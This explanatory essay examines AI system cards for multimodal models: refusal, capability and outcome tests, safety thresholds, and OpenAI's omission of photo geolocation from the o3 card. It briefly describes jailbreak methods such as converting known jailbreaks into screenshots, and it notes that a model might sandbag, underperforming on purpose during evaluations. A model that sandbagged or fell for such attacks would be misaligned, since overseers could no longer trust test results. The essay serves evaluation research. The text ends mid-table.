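# What system cards disclose about the capabilities of multimodal frontier models

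## What a system card is, and what changes when a model sees, speaks and draws

A system card is a public safety document that a developer releases with an AI model or product. It describes what the model can do, how testers tried to make it cause harm, and which safeguards the developer put in place. Many current models take in photographs and speech as well as text, or produce pictures, voices and video, and each of these abilities gives the developer more to test and disclose.

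### From model cards to system cards

The system card descends from the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a one-to-two-page record of what it is for, how well it performs and where it fails. They were responding to failures discovered only after companies had put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Overall accuracy can be high despite such errors, so Mitchell, Wu and colleagues asked for results by group and by combinations such as age and race.

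The template has nine parts: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that may change performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Under intended use, the developer also lists uses the model is unfit for, an idea that came from warning labels on food and toys. Mitchell and colleagues offered the parts as suggestions to adapt to each model and its readers, and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

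A model card describes only the trained model, but few people use a trained model on its own. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) addressed this problem by introducing a pilot card for the software that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. It gave the example of an image classifier, a model that predicts what a picture contains. One product may use the classifier to flag harmful posts and another may use it to recommend posts people will enjoy, so a reader learns little about either product from a card about the classifier alone. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper behind the pilot, proposed an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use data.

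*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. In a chatbot, the other parts include the interface, the connections to other tools and data, and the filters that block some requests. These parts can make the product safer or less safe than the model alone. The product may stop dangerous answers that the model would otherwise give, or it may make a model that looks harmless in isolation more worrying by connecting it to the web.

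OpenAI applied the form to generative models, which produce new text or media. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, cites both model cards and system cards as its inspiration in a footnote. The document is eighteen pages long, including references and an appendix, while the inventors of the model card intended one or two pages.

The developer writes the card about its own product and usually publishes it at release, when the model may already be fairly old. GPT-4V finished training in 2022 and early users had access from March 2023, but the card came out on 25 September 2023, when OpenAI was making the feature broadly available. A card also covers the product only as it was at launch. When OpenAI opened a web page of continuing test results, it said that system cards "describe safety metrics at launch", while the new page would carry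 later measurements (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*). If a product changes after release, the developer can publish an addendum that extends the existing card. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which now collects these documents, listed cards for GPT-6 Cyber, the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1, along with several addenda to the GPT-6 cards.

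The cards proposed in 2018 were meant for engineers, companies choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model's output. Outsiders read system cards closely. Five days after OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, the blogger Willison (2025) noted that the section on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in its system card had drawn attention. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, academics graded the company on passages from the same card and gave it a zero for disclosure of how it had acquired its training data.

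Companies use different names for these documents. When Sidhpurwala and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for their most capable models, while Google published model cards for its Gemini and Gemma models and Microsoft published "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products. Meta had 22 system cards, mostly on the ranking systems behind Facebook and Instagram and aimed at ordinary users, so a Meta system card and an OpenAI system card can be very different documents. In April 2026, *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) described model cards as an industry norm and noted that major laboratories publish detailed system cards alongside new releases. It criticized companies that sell software for detecting child abuse material as an exception, because they provide almost no such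 documentation.

### What a modality is, and how it adds risk

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, image, audio or video, and a multimodal model handles more than one. GPT-4V, for example, accepts images as input. Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for visually impaired people, used it to describe photographs that blind users took with their phones, and by September 2023 its 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* covers a speech-to-speech model, which takes spoken input and answers aloud. The web page for OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) describes DALL·E 3 as a model that takes a text prompt and generates a new image. OpenAI's Sora made short video clips from written descriptions.

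Any new type of input gives users a new way to misuse a model. A filter that scans only typed text for dangerous requests will miss one that a user writes on paper, photographs and uploads. Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI tested this kind of evasion by converting a large set of known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) into screenshots. It also replaced words in harmful sentences with pictures, such as a knife for "kill". A picture and text that are harmless separately but harmful together are harder to catch, because a filter that examines each one separately will pass both.

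Photographs also contain information about people who never agreed to take part. Users in the GPT-4V trial asked who was in a picture or what illness a person might have. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify people, and reported that it refused more than 98% of the time in internal tests. This limited what the model could do for blind testers, who had pleaded to know what the people around them looked like, as any sighted person can. OpenAI said it was working on a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone.

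Some problems with image input are simple errors. One blind tester complained that the model had confidently read out an item that was not on the menu. Other testers found that GPT-4V misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures and gave inconsistent readings of medical images. OpenAI concluded that nobody should use the model for medical purposes.

A new type of output changes what users can make and share. OpenAI cited earlier research in which people were more likely to believe a statement, true or false, when a picture accompanied it. It warned that image generators combined with fluent text might make disinformation easier to produce, and added that a proper assessment would have to consider who was spreading the material, how widely, and whether the image carried a watermark. Watermarks are a form of provenance, as is metadata showing that AI made a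 picture, recording or video. OpenAI lists provenance among the topics for its card on ChatGPT Images 2.6.

Other risks appear only when a modality is combined with a tool. On the web page for the o3 card, OpenAI (2025) explained that o3 and the smaller o4-mini can crop or transform an image, search the web and run code while reasoning. A model without tools has to interpret a photograph from what it learned in training, but one with these tools can enlarge a blurred shop sign, search for the name and check its guess against the results. Cropping and web search are each harmless, so a developer who tests them separately could easily overlook what they make possible together, such as photo geolocation, which is working out where a photograph was taken from what it shows.

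### Red teaming, safeguards and the threshold for severe harm

Red teaming is the practice of having people attack a system before release to find out how it can cause harm. For GPT-4V, OpenAI recruited outside experts and reported their findings in six areas, including medical advice, hateful content and weaknesses specific to images. In one example of an image weakness, testers showed the model the flags of several states and asked which state to move to, and it favoured whichever flag came first. In a report for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI described giving red teamers successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before deployment. According to the GPT-4o card, the company then turns their findings into repeatable measurements and builds safeguards. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but it gives a poor idea of how often ordinary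 users will meet it, and it misses failures that testers don't think to try.

The resulting safeguards come in layers, which OpenAI calls its safety stack. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, then adds separate programs around it. For GPT-4V, OpenAI used software to extract any written words from uploaded images, then scored those words with the same kind of classifier it used on typed text. With the training and the added refusal system combined, OpenAI measured a 100% refusal rate on a set of forbidden requests in screenshot form. The stack for an image generator has other parts. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that ChatGPT, which writes the prompts for the image model, may refuse to write one, and that further classifiers examine the prompts. Users see only the combined effect of these layers, so they cannot easily tell whether the model lacks an ability or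 the product blocks it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The three tracked categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A field qualifies only if it offers a plausible and measurable path to severe harm, nobody could have caused that harm with the tools of about 2021, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model reaches the High threshold in a category when it significantly increases an existing danger. In biology and chemistry, this means giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High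 until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The next threshold, Critical, covers unprecedented dangers and requires safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

OpenAI first published the policy in December 2023. In the April 2025 revision, it stopped specifically evaluating models' ability to persuade, where recent models had already reached "medium" risk, and abolished the "low" and "medium" levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A day later OpenAI released o3 and reported that it fell below High in all three categories. It later rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, and in September 2026 it rated a model Critical for the first time, in *Path to Astra*. GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI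 launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The categories may change again, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

None of the three categories directly concerns sight, speech or pictures. If a stalker finds a woman's home from the view through her window, the harm to her is serious but far smaller than thousands of deaths. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety stack also deals with lesser harms like this, but the framework sets no threshold for them. Unless a law requires disclosure, the developer therefore largely decides whether a card mentions a model's ability to locate photos. OpenAI discussed this ability in the GPT-4V card in 2023. In 2025 users discovered how good o3 was at it, and journalists found no mention of it in o3's card.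 Which capabilities must a card report, and what happens when the public finds one it left out?

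## Capability, refusal and outcome: what the tests in a card measure

The tests in a system card can measure capability, refusal or outcome. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a stranger and asks for the person's name. A capability test measures how often the model gives the right name when it tries. A refusal test measures how often it declines. An outcome test measures how often a harmful answer reaches the user after all the product's safeguards have acted. Developers report all three as percentages in similar tables, so readers need to know which one a number measures before they can judge what the card leaves out.

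### How the tests relate

If a model answers a fraction *a* of requests, gets a fraction *c* of those answers right, and has no other safeguards around it, correct names reach users in *a* × *c* of cases. A refusal test measures *a*, and a capability test measures *c*, provided the model is as accurate on the requests it answers as on any others.

Suppose two models each refuse 98% of requests. When they do answer, the weaker model gets the name right 10% of the time and the stronger one 90%. The weaker model then gives a correct name for 0.2% of all requests and the stronger one for 1.8%, nine times as often, although their refusal scores are the same. A prompt that defeated the refusals altogether would raise those rates to 10% and 90%.

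The GPT-4V card distinguishes between refusals and accuracy. Refusals are the percentage of answers in which the model declined a risky request, and accuracy is how often it picked the right answer out of five. OpenAI planned both kinds of test for person identification, but it measured only accuracy on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and only refusals on requests for illicit advice.

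Refusal tests have since become broader. For OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), an automated grader checked whether each answer broke the company's policy, so a model could pass by declining or by replying harmlessly. The grader also checked whether the model answered innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Without that check, a model that declined everything would look perfectly safe. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 answered 84% of the harmless requests in its standard set, so it wrongly declined the rest.

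A refusal test stops being useful once every model does well on it. In its card for ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for the user, OpenAI wrote that recent models scored so close to perfect on its standard set of forbidden requests that the results no longer showed small changes in safety. OpenAI also has a harder set, on which o3 and o1 both scored 0.92 overall, but on threatening hate speech o3 scored 0.82 and o1 scored 0.91.

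Some results in a card fit none of the three kinds. OpenAI looked for weaknesses in o3's handling of images by showing red teamers anonymous answers from GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini side by side and asking which was least safe. It turned their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The testers generally saw o3 and o4-mini as safer than o1, and all three as safer than GPT-4o. These scores only compare the four models with each other, so even the one rated safest could be unsafe.

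Nearly half of the 60 widely used benchmarks in one analysis showed saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close together to separate them well. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite that analysis in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models. They recommend reporting capability, behavioural robustness (how well safe behaviour holds up) and disclosure separately, rather than merging them into a single safety score. They treat a system card as authoritative about the tests a developer says it ran, but not as independent evidence that one company's model is safer than another's.

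### Person identification: from two tests to one

For the GPT-4V tests, OpenAI used photographs of celebrities and members of Congress from public datasets, and pictures of employees to stand in for private and semi-private individuals. It reported a refusal rate of more than 98% and said it could bring the model's accuracy down to 0%. The 0% score shows that the model was declining to answer, because a model guessing at random among five options would be right about 20% of the time. It doesn't show whether the model recognized the faces.

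In an appendix, OpenAI charted how well the model could identify people on two tasks: picking out a person from one or more pictures using a reference photograph, and naming prominent celebrities and politicians from a single picture. A reader in 2023 could therefore see the refusal rate and also get some idea of what the model could do without refusals, at least with famous people.

OpenAI similarly tested how accurately GPT-4V recognized race, gender and age in two public collections of face photographs. It found similar accuracy across groups, then trained the model to refuse most such requests. It added that even a model equally accurate for everyone could harm some groups more than others, depending on how people used it.

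In the April 2025 card for o3, OpenAI wrote that it had studied the models' "ability to identify people in photos". The table that follows contains these scores:

| Test | Type of prompt | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person identification | Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Person identification | Adversarial | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Ungrounded inference | Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
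| Ungrounded inference | Adversarial | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

OpenAI did not label the measure, but these are almost certainly refusal scores, because it had trained the models to refuse such requests and counted a higher number as an improvement over o1. On this reading, o3 is clearly better defended than o1, since it refused 95% of the adversarial prompts and o1 refused only 77%.

But readers can no longer tell how well the model recognizes people. o3 might be far better at it than GPT-4V, or no better. The table doesn't show whether o3 gave the right name, the wrong name or only a few hints when an adversarial prompt succeeded. The risk also depends on whether o3 can identify only celebrities or also private people, who have the most to fear from a stranger with a photograph. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used or what made some of them adversarial.

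The missing number matters more because refusals sometimes fail. A 5% failure rate is low for someone who asks once, but a determined user can keep asking. If every new adversarial prompt had an independent 5% chance of working, 14 prompts would give the user a better than even chance of success. At o1's failure rate, three would be enough. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one trick will probably resist a slight variation on it. But a user who finds a trick that works can reuse it and share it with others.

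o3's tools complicate the matter further, because the model could reach a name by reading a badge or finding the same picture in a news story, without recognizing the face at all. A test of whether the model knows a face from memory would miss this route. A useful capability test would have to let the model use its tools on photographs of people who had agreed to take part.

In the same card, OpenAI reported both capability and refusals for biology, but only refusals for faces. It tested "helpful-only" versions of o3 and o4-mini, modified to answer instead of refusing, on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. These versions scored above 20% in every category, while the versions meant for release consistently refused the questions on operational planning.

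### Where a refusal score is enough

An ungrounded inference is a conclusion about someone that the user's picture and text don't justify. One of OpenAI's examples is a user uploading a photograph of people and asking "who is more dangerous?" When red teamers asked an early version of GPT-4V to advise a woman in a picture, its answer was about body weight and body positivity. OpenAI then trained the model on examples from red teaming, after which the model refused every request for an ungrounded inference in the company's internal tests. OpenAI called this a conservative approach and hoped to let later models answer more questions about people where the risk was low.

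Here the refusal score covers most of what a reader needs, so the lack of an accuracy score isn't a serious gap. Nobody can tell from a face who is dangerous, so there is no skill for a capability test to measure, and the harm comes from the model answering at all. The boundary between questions a picture can and can't answer may shift as models improve, though. OpenAI's other example is "what job does she have?", which a picture alone typically can't answer. But a model that can enlarge the logo on a jacket might work out the right answer, which would raise the same privacy question as naming her.

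### Outcome tests: ChatGPT Images 2.5

An image generator can stop a harmful picture at several points, so counting only the model's own refusals would miss much of the protection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026), which covers two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, describes three checks. A language model first checks the request, and then a separate safety model examines the text and any pictures the user has uploaded. After the image model draws the picture, the safety model examines the result before the user sees it.

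OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures, and sorted the results into three columns. For Sunburst, 77.0% were "safe generation", where the prompt led to a harmless picture. Another 21.9% were "unsafe generation blocked", where the safeguards stopped the prompt and the user saw no picture. The remaining 1.09% were "unsafe generation presented", where a picture broke the rules and would have reached the user.

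The 1.09% depends partly on how often the prompts led to harmless pictures, which gave the safeguards nothing to block. Excluding those pictures, which leaves 22.99% of cases, shows how well the safeguards worked. They blocked about 95% of the remaining cases (21.9 of the 22.99 percentage points). The last column of this table repeats the calculation for each of OpenAI's policy areas.

| Policy area (Sunburst) | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe and shown | Share of non-safe cases blocked |
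|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |
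| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

Prompts about wrongdoing had the highest rate of unsafe pictures shown, at 2.86%. Most of these prompts led to safe pictures, a larger share than average, but the safeguards missed more than a fifth of the unsafe ones. The safeguards worked much better on sexual content, stopping 99% of unsafe pictures, although only about one sexual prompt in ten led to a safe picture.

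The 95% is probably slightly too high. OpenAI counted a prompt as blocked when the safeguards stopped it and the user saw no picture. That includes prompts that never reached the image model, some of which might have produced harmless pictures. If so, the safeguards caught a smaller share of the truly harmful cases than the table suggests.

The "safe" column is also ambiguous, because a model may produce a harmless picture either by steering the request somewhere acceptable or by trying to draw the forbidden thing and failing. Only a capability test would distinguish the two, and the difference matters if the next version draws better. OpenAI warned in the card that, without safeguards, the new model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes (fake images of real people or events), but it reported no measurement of that realism. The outcome table counts each fake as one unsafe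 picture, whether it is crude or convincing.

Percentages from different cards may not be comparable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports that the safeguards missed 27 harmful pictures out of 3,112, or 0.87%, but the September card lists a rate of 1.64% for the same system. The difference must come from the prompts, the grading or the setup, so the two rates don't show a trend.

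### Small samples and hostile prompts

The zero for extremism, apparently the best result in the table, may come from a very small test. OpenAI gave percentages without the number of prompts. The extremism figures fit a set of as few as 39 prompts, with 33 safe pictures, 6 blocked and no unsafe ones shown, against 30, 8 and 1 for Images 2.0. This is an inference from the rounding, and a multiple of 39 would fit just as well.

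A system could easily avoid failure on 39 prompts by luck. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of no failures in 39 independent tries would be (1 − *p*)^39, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 7%. So a system that fails on one such prompt in fourteen could still show no failures in 39 tries. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to make a similar point about a different kind of test, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

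In the o3 card, OpenAI explained o4-mini's low score of 0.93 on extremist propaganda by noting that the model had correctly refused 28 of only 30 prompts. From those counts, a reader can calculate that the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Such detail is rare in the wider field. A review of 445 benchmark articles, which Ulurmak and Kurban cite, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

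OpenAI ran a statistical test for Images 2.5, and the results are modest. It put the same prompts through the old and new systems and used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where the two systems differed. For sexual content, the share of unsafe pictures shown fell from 2.07% to 0.52%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which the old system let through four unsafe pictures and the new one let through one. Even if the new system fixed three failures and added none, a split that lopsided would arise by chance one time in four.

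OpenAI noted that none of the changes in the share of unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant. That includes the apparent worsening on wrongdoing, where the rate rose from 2.45% to 2.86%, which could be a single extra picture. The statistically significant changes were in the shares of safe pictures and blocked cases. Across all prompts, the safe share rose from 75.2% to 77.0% and the blocked share fell from 23.1% to 21.9%. OpenAI marked both columns "higher is better", but a system that turns more hostile prompts into harmless pictures will have less to block.

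OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The tables compare two models with Images 2.0 on three outcomes in ten rows, which makes 60 comparisons. About three of them would look significant by chance if nothing had changed. Twelve looked significant, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them, although the comparisons overlap and no single result is reliable on its own.

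Testing more prompts would not remove the other limits. An automated system labelled the pictures and may have mislabelled some. The results also apply only to a fixed set of prompts and to the safeguards as OpenAI had configured them, while people trying to get around the safeguards can change their approach when one fails.

The results also do not show how often ordinary users will see a harmful picture, because OpenAI wrote the prompts to cause trouble. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which announced the next version eight weeks later, reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its products. Nearly all real requests are innocent, so multiplying this number by 1.09% would give a figure that is far too high, more than 40 million harmful pictures a week. The figure would be about 4,400 a week if one request in 10,000 were as hostile as the test prompts, and about 44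 if one in a million were. The card does not include the share of hostile requests, so nobody can tell which of these figures is closer.

### Severe-risk tests that involve images

The tests described so far cover harms to individuals and ordinary breaches of policy. For the severe harms in its tracked categories, OpenAI usually tests capability first, to find out whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe if its safeguards failed. How it treats images in these tests has changed considerably since 2023.

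In a footnote to the GPT-4V card, OpenAI carried over its earlier assessment of GPT-4 for weapons development, self-replication and similar dangers, saying that image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories". It reported no separate test to support this. The red teamers' findings made the claim fairly plausible at the time. GPT-4V could read specialized diagrams from scientific papers, but it sometimes combined neighbouring labels into terms that don't exist, and it overlooked mathematical symbols. It would give information about making a dangerous synthetic opioid, but the information was unreliable.

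By April 2025, OpenAI was using a test that included pictures to assess severe risks. It gave o3 and other models 350 multiple-choice questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The questions were unpublished, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Diagnosing a failed experiment is a practical skill that people normally learn in a laboratory, often by looking at results. A model that could do it from a photograph might make up for some of the experience a novice lacks.

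Every model, including the older GPT-4o, scored above the human average of 40%. This shows that by 2025 models could answer questions of this kind better than the average person in the comparison group, but it makes the test a poor guide to what was new about o3. OpenAI did not describe a version of the test without the pictures, so a reader cannot tell how much of the score came from looking at images and how much from knowing virology.

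OpenAI nevertheless placed o3 below the High threshold, and results on its other biology tests show why the decision was close. In one, models had to find serious errors in 108 laboratory protocols and write out corrections. None matched the 54% scored by the combined answers of a group of scientists with PhDs, and just one, a helpful-only o3 with web browsing, beat the median scientist's 42%. The models did better on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that specialists rarely write down. On these, o3 scored above the 80th percentile of scientists with PhDs (63%) but below their consensus score (80%).

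OpenAI concluded that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also said that several tests suggested its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. OpenAI would have rated the models High if they could give that help.

OpenAI tested whether Images 2.5, which answers only in pictures, could give dangerous help. It took existing biology and cybersecurity questions for language models and instructed the image model to draw its answers. Each picture had to include visible reasoning and a final answer. Graders marked only the final answer, using the same criteria as in the original tests. OpenAI ran no test for AI self-improvement because it considered image models unable to write and run code in the way this would require.

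OpenAI reported that neither version of Images 2.5 reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. It gave no scores, so a reader cannot tell whether the models fell just short or got nearly everything wrong. The results could also understate what the models know, because the models drew their answers. A model that works out the right answer but garbles the lettering may fail the question, and a picture has limited room for reasoning.

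OpenAI applied the biological safeguards for a High model anyway, as it had for Images 2.0 after a bioweapons expert judged that some of that model's pictures might help a novice. The expert considered whether someone could use the model's infographics and similar pictures, while the September test graded answers to questions. A model could do poorly on the questions and still produce a clear and dangerous diagram, so the September result gives little reason to discard the expert's finding.

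A safety model checks every picture and prompt against a biological policy written for images. OpenAI stated that this safety model performs about as well as its text monitors on recall (the share of dangerous pictures it catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct), but published no figures for either. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for patterns of misuse afterwards, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

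### Why a capability result is a lower bound

A test can show that a model is able to solve a problem, provided it hasn't seen the answer beforehand, but a failure shows only that the model failed under those conditions. It might have succeeded with a different prompt, more time or a useful tool. For this reason, OpenAI described its results for o3 as a "lower bound" on what the model could do, and listed further prompting, extra training and longer attempts among the things that might reveal more. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability.

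The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve independent attempts. OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if o3 succeeded within twelve attempts. By that measure, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges, but it would have scored lower with a single attempt at each.

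Test results also depend on the tools and hints a model is given. Web browsing raised the score of the release version of o3 by 7% on the questions about specialists' unwritten knowledge. In a simulated attack on a small online shop, o3 failed both on its own and with a rough plan, but it succeeded fairly often when OpenAI supplied part of the computer code for the solution. Reporting only the failure would have hidden how close o3 came with assistance. By September 2026 OpenAI was including such assistance in its description of a threshold. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that the Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra refers to what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

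Test results also depend on which version of the model was tested. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi complained that OpenAI had largely tested something other than the o1 it released. He found many of the severe-risk scores too low to take seriously as a measure of what o1 could do, even allowing for a weaker earlier version. If he was right, the card reported a true lower bound on o1's capabilities, but one too low to be much use. A reader who treated the results as a ceiling would have underestimated the model, whether they came from an early version or from weak elicitation.

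A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR, a research nonprofit that tested o3 before its release, saw no sign of sandbagging in the model's outputs, according to OpenAI's summary. But METR said the outputs might not have revealed it. It also warned that outsiders who test a model after training can give only limited assurances.

Other errors inflate scores. A model can guess correctly on a multiple-choice question, and a model with web access may find the published answer without doing the reasoning the question was meant to test. OpenAI calls the second problem contamination and left browsing models out of some of its charts because of it. Looking up answers is less clearly an error when the concern is misuse, because a model that finds dangerous instructions online and explains them to a novice can enable much the same harm as one that works them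 out itself.

Since a failed test cannot rule out an ability, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as High capability before the evidence was conclusive. It did this in biology for ChatGPT agent, while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It made the same decision for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

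This is a sensible response to uncertain tests, but it makes the label harder to interpret. Strong safeguards may mean that a model passed the threshold, that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had, or, as with Images 2.5, that the model tested below the threshold and OpenAI chose to be careful. Readers need the scores as well as the label to tell which explanation applies. Photo geolocation gets no such label, so the developer's own capability test may be the public's only warning.

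## Photo geolocation: reported in 2023, missing in 2025

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for photo geolocation, so the difference between the company's 2023 and 2025 system cards shows what a developer treats as safety-relevant when it must judge for itself.

### What OpenAI reported in 2023

OpenAI listed its geolocation tests in the GPT-4V card under privacy, next to person identification. It used public collections of photographs to measure what it called broad geolocation, such as naming the city. It said the ability could help users find a place or an item, but warned that someone could also use the model to locate people "who do not wish their location to be known". OpenAI considered the danger limited because GPT-4V usually could not narrow a location beyond the city, which made it less likely that anyone could find a person's precise location "via the model alone".

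In this entry of only a few sentences, OpenAI disclosed that the ability existed, whom it might harm and roughly how far it went. OpenAI gave no score, so nobody can calculate how much later models improved. It also listed no refusal test for locations, though it listed one for faces. Early users were already asking about places. A fifth of the prompts that OpenAI sampled from its developer trial asked for general descriptions or explanations of a picture, including "where" questions.

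OpenAI's reassurance depended on the 2023 model locating photos only to the city level and using only what it had learned in training. A more knowledgeable model could locate photos more precisely, and one with web search would no longer be limited to what it had learned.

### The o3 card and the craze

Both things had happened by 16 April 2025, when OpenAI published the system card for o3, a model with cropping and search tools. In the card's introduction, OpenAI credited o3 and o4-mini with "strong visual perception and analysis". Yet the card contains no geolocation test, no refusal score for location questions and no warning about them.

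Besides the person identification tests, OpenAI reported perfect scores for o3 on two related sets of prompts about sensitive personal data, but didn't say whether any of those prompts included a picture. Its refusal tests for combined text and images covered only sexual content and self-harm. A reader could easily take the perfect scores as a sign that o3 would keep somebody's address private.

By the next afternoon, people were showing off the geolocation ability that the card had left out. BGR (2025) reported on 17 April that users were getting o3 and o4-mini to work out locations from shop signs, street markings and menus, even in blurry pictures. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* (2025) reported that many asked ChatGPT to pretend it was playing GeoGuessr, an online game of guessing locations from pictures. TechRadar's *You can't hide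 from ChatGPT* called o3 "shockingly good" at the task and noted that the model didn't need the GPS data that cameras often store with a picture.

In a statement to TechCrunch, summarized by Tom's Hardware, OpenAI said that while it worked on improving visual reasoning, it also trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information. It added that it would act when it saw evidence of users breaking its policies.

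The reply establishes that OpenAI had some protection in place, but not whether the company had tested geolocation before release, how accurate o3 was, or whether OpenAI counted a photograph's location as private information. If it didn't, the refusal training would not stop these requests. OpenAI also can't act against abuse it doesn't notice, and a stalker who uploads a picture of a house and asks where it is may send the same request as someone hoping to buy it.

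### What DoxBench measured

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the best evidence on o3. Doxing means publishing someone's private information, such as a home address, often with malicious intent. The researchers built DoxBench from 500 photographs they took with iPhones in six parts of California, including Los Angeles and San Francisco. They sorted most of the pictures into three levels of risk. Pictures at the lowest level show an identifiable person away from home, those at the middle level show a home or its immediate surroundings with no identifiable person, and those at the highest level show an identifiable person together with a home or its immediate surroundings. The researchers posed for the pictures themselves and took none inside private homes.

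The study tested 13 models on the photographs and compared their results with those of 268 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The recruits could search the web but had less than six months' experience with geolocation. In the main test, o3 had no tools.

The answer rate is the share of photographs for which a model gave a specific address in the required format. A model that gave no address may have refused or been unable to identify the location. Luo and colleagues measured how far each address given was from the true location and reported the mean and median distances. A few guesses in the wrong state can raise the mean a great deal but hardly affect the median.

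An answer counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true location. California's Consumer Privacy Act uses the same distance to define precise geolocation, which it treats as sensitive personal information. A circle of that radius covers about one square kilometre, which in a dense city could contain thousands of homes. A precise answer therefore usually won't identify a house, but it narrows the search from a whole city to an area someone could walk around in an afternoon.

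This table gives results for a single guess per photograph. The last column divides the share of precise locations by the answer rate.

| | Answered | Median error | Precise, share of all photographs | Precise, share of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 6.1 km | 13.8% | 17% |
| o4-mini | 53.8% | 7.0 km | 12.1% | 22% |
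| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 15.6% | 3.4 km | 4.9% | 31% |

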